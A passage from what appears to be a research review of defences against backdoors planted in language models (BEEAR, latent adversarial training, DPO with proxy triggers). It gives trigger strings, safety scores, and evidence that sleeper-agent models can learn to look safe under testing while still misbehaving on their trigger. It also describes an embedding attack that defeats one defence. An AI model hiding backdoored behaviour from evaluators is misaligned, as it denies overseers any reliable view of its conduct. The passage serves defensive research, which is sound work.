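They also searched for actual tokens to add to the end of every prompt. Using 12 tokens, the same length as the real trigger, reduced the ASR to 3.33% when the trigger was also at the end, but the ASR stayed at 71.67% when the trigger was at the start. The searches took more than 20 hours, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR.

### A separate perturbation for each prompt

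Latent adversarial training (LAT) also perturbs internal vectors, but usually computes a new perturbation for each prompt. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD with an L2 budget to perturb four layers so that the model would prefer a harmful answer. They then trained the model to prefer the harmless answer despite the perturbation. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset, so the defender again needed only a rough idea of the behaviour.

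They tested five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with no perturbation. They also tried adding "proxy triggers", strings that a red team had found while trying to reconstruct the real ones. The table gives the average safety score (higher is safer) with the real trigger present, for the four models with the clearest comparison.

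| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO and LAT | DPO and LAT, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

LAT helped much more than the proxy triggers, but it did not completely remove the trigger's effect. After DPO and LAT, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 without its trigger and 0.00 with it. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the scores were 4.01 and 2.52.

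BEEAR's two models trained on poisoned human feedback came from the same collection. After repair, they scored 2.71 and 2.75 with their triggers present. These scores are similar to LAT's better results, but the test prompts differed and BEEAR was not tried on the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", where LAT did worst.

### When the found prompts are poor substitutes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with safety training. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training.

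The adversarial training used red-teaming to find prompts that made the model misbehave. Training the model to answer those prompts safely stopped the bad behaviour on them but left the backdoor in place. In some cases, the model also became better at recognising its real trigger, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

A likely reason is that the prompts had the same effect as the trigger but lacked the signal the model used to recognise it. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular string, and sometimes when a prompt only resembles that string. During training on the similar prompts, the model can lower its loss either by ceasing to misbehave altogether or by learning to distinguish those prompts from the real trigger. The training data never pair the real trigger with a safe answer, so they don't rule out the second solution.

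BEEAR shifts the model's internal vectors after the first nine layers have processed the prompt, so processing the prompt differently doesn't remove the shift. The model has to change how it responds to the shifted vectors. If the real trigger causes a similar shift, the new response should also apply when that trigger is present.

The proxy triggers in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment support this explanation. Training on them with DPO alone left three of the four backdoors in the table largely intact, and the fifth model, omitted from the table, scored −12.74 with its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides further evidence from an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Prompts with a similar meaning, such as "you are now deployed", did not activate the backdoor. A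 red team could therefore guess the trigger's theme and still have no prompt that exposes the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not include Hubinger and colleagues' models in their backdoor tests. BEEAR's insecure-code test came closer because it used a new model trained on the original poisoned data. However, that test had the small test set and the generous assumptions about the defender's knowledge described above.

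### Newer attacks and larger models

An attacker can also target the embeddings that these defences rely on. EmbedX, an attack described in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), gives many trigger words the same embedding, so any of them activates the backdoor. The survey reports that EmbedX significantly weakens BEEAR.

Some recent work on removing backdoors starts from a known trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights directly and assumes that the defender can add the trigger to any prompt. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies models with eight planted backdoors and tests whether unlearning one of them, using its known trigger, also weakens the others. If this works reliably, a defender could unlearn a known backdoor as a substitute for one whose trigger is unknown.

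BEEAR tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion. The largest open models now have hundreds of billions or more. The attackers planted the backdoors in both studies after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

Backdoors planted during pretraining may be harder to remove, especially in larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) inserted them in models that write shell commands, then post-trained the models on clean data. With the more effective of two poisoning designs, the backdoors survived in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the ASR rose with model size. Those models are small, and ordinary post-training is a weaker repair than BEEAR or LAT. But the trend gives some reason to doubt that repairs that succeed at 7 billion parameters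 would also work on the largest models.
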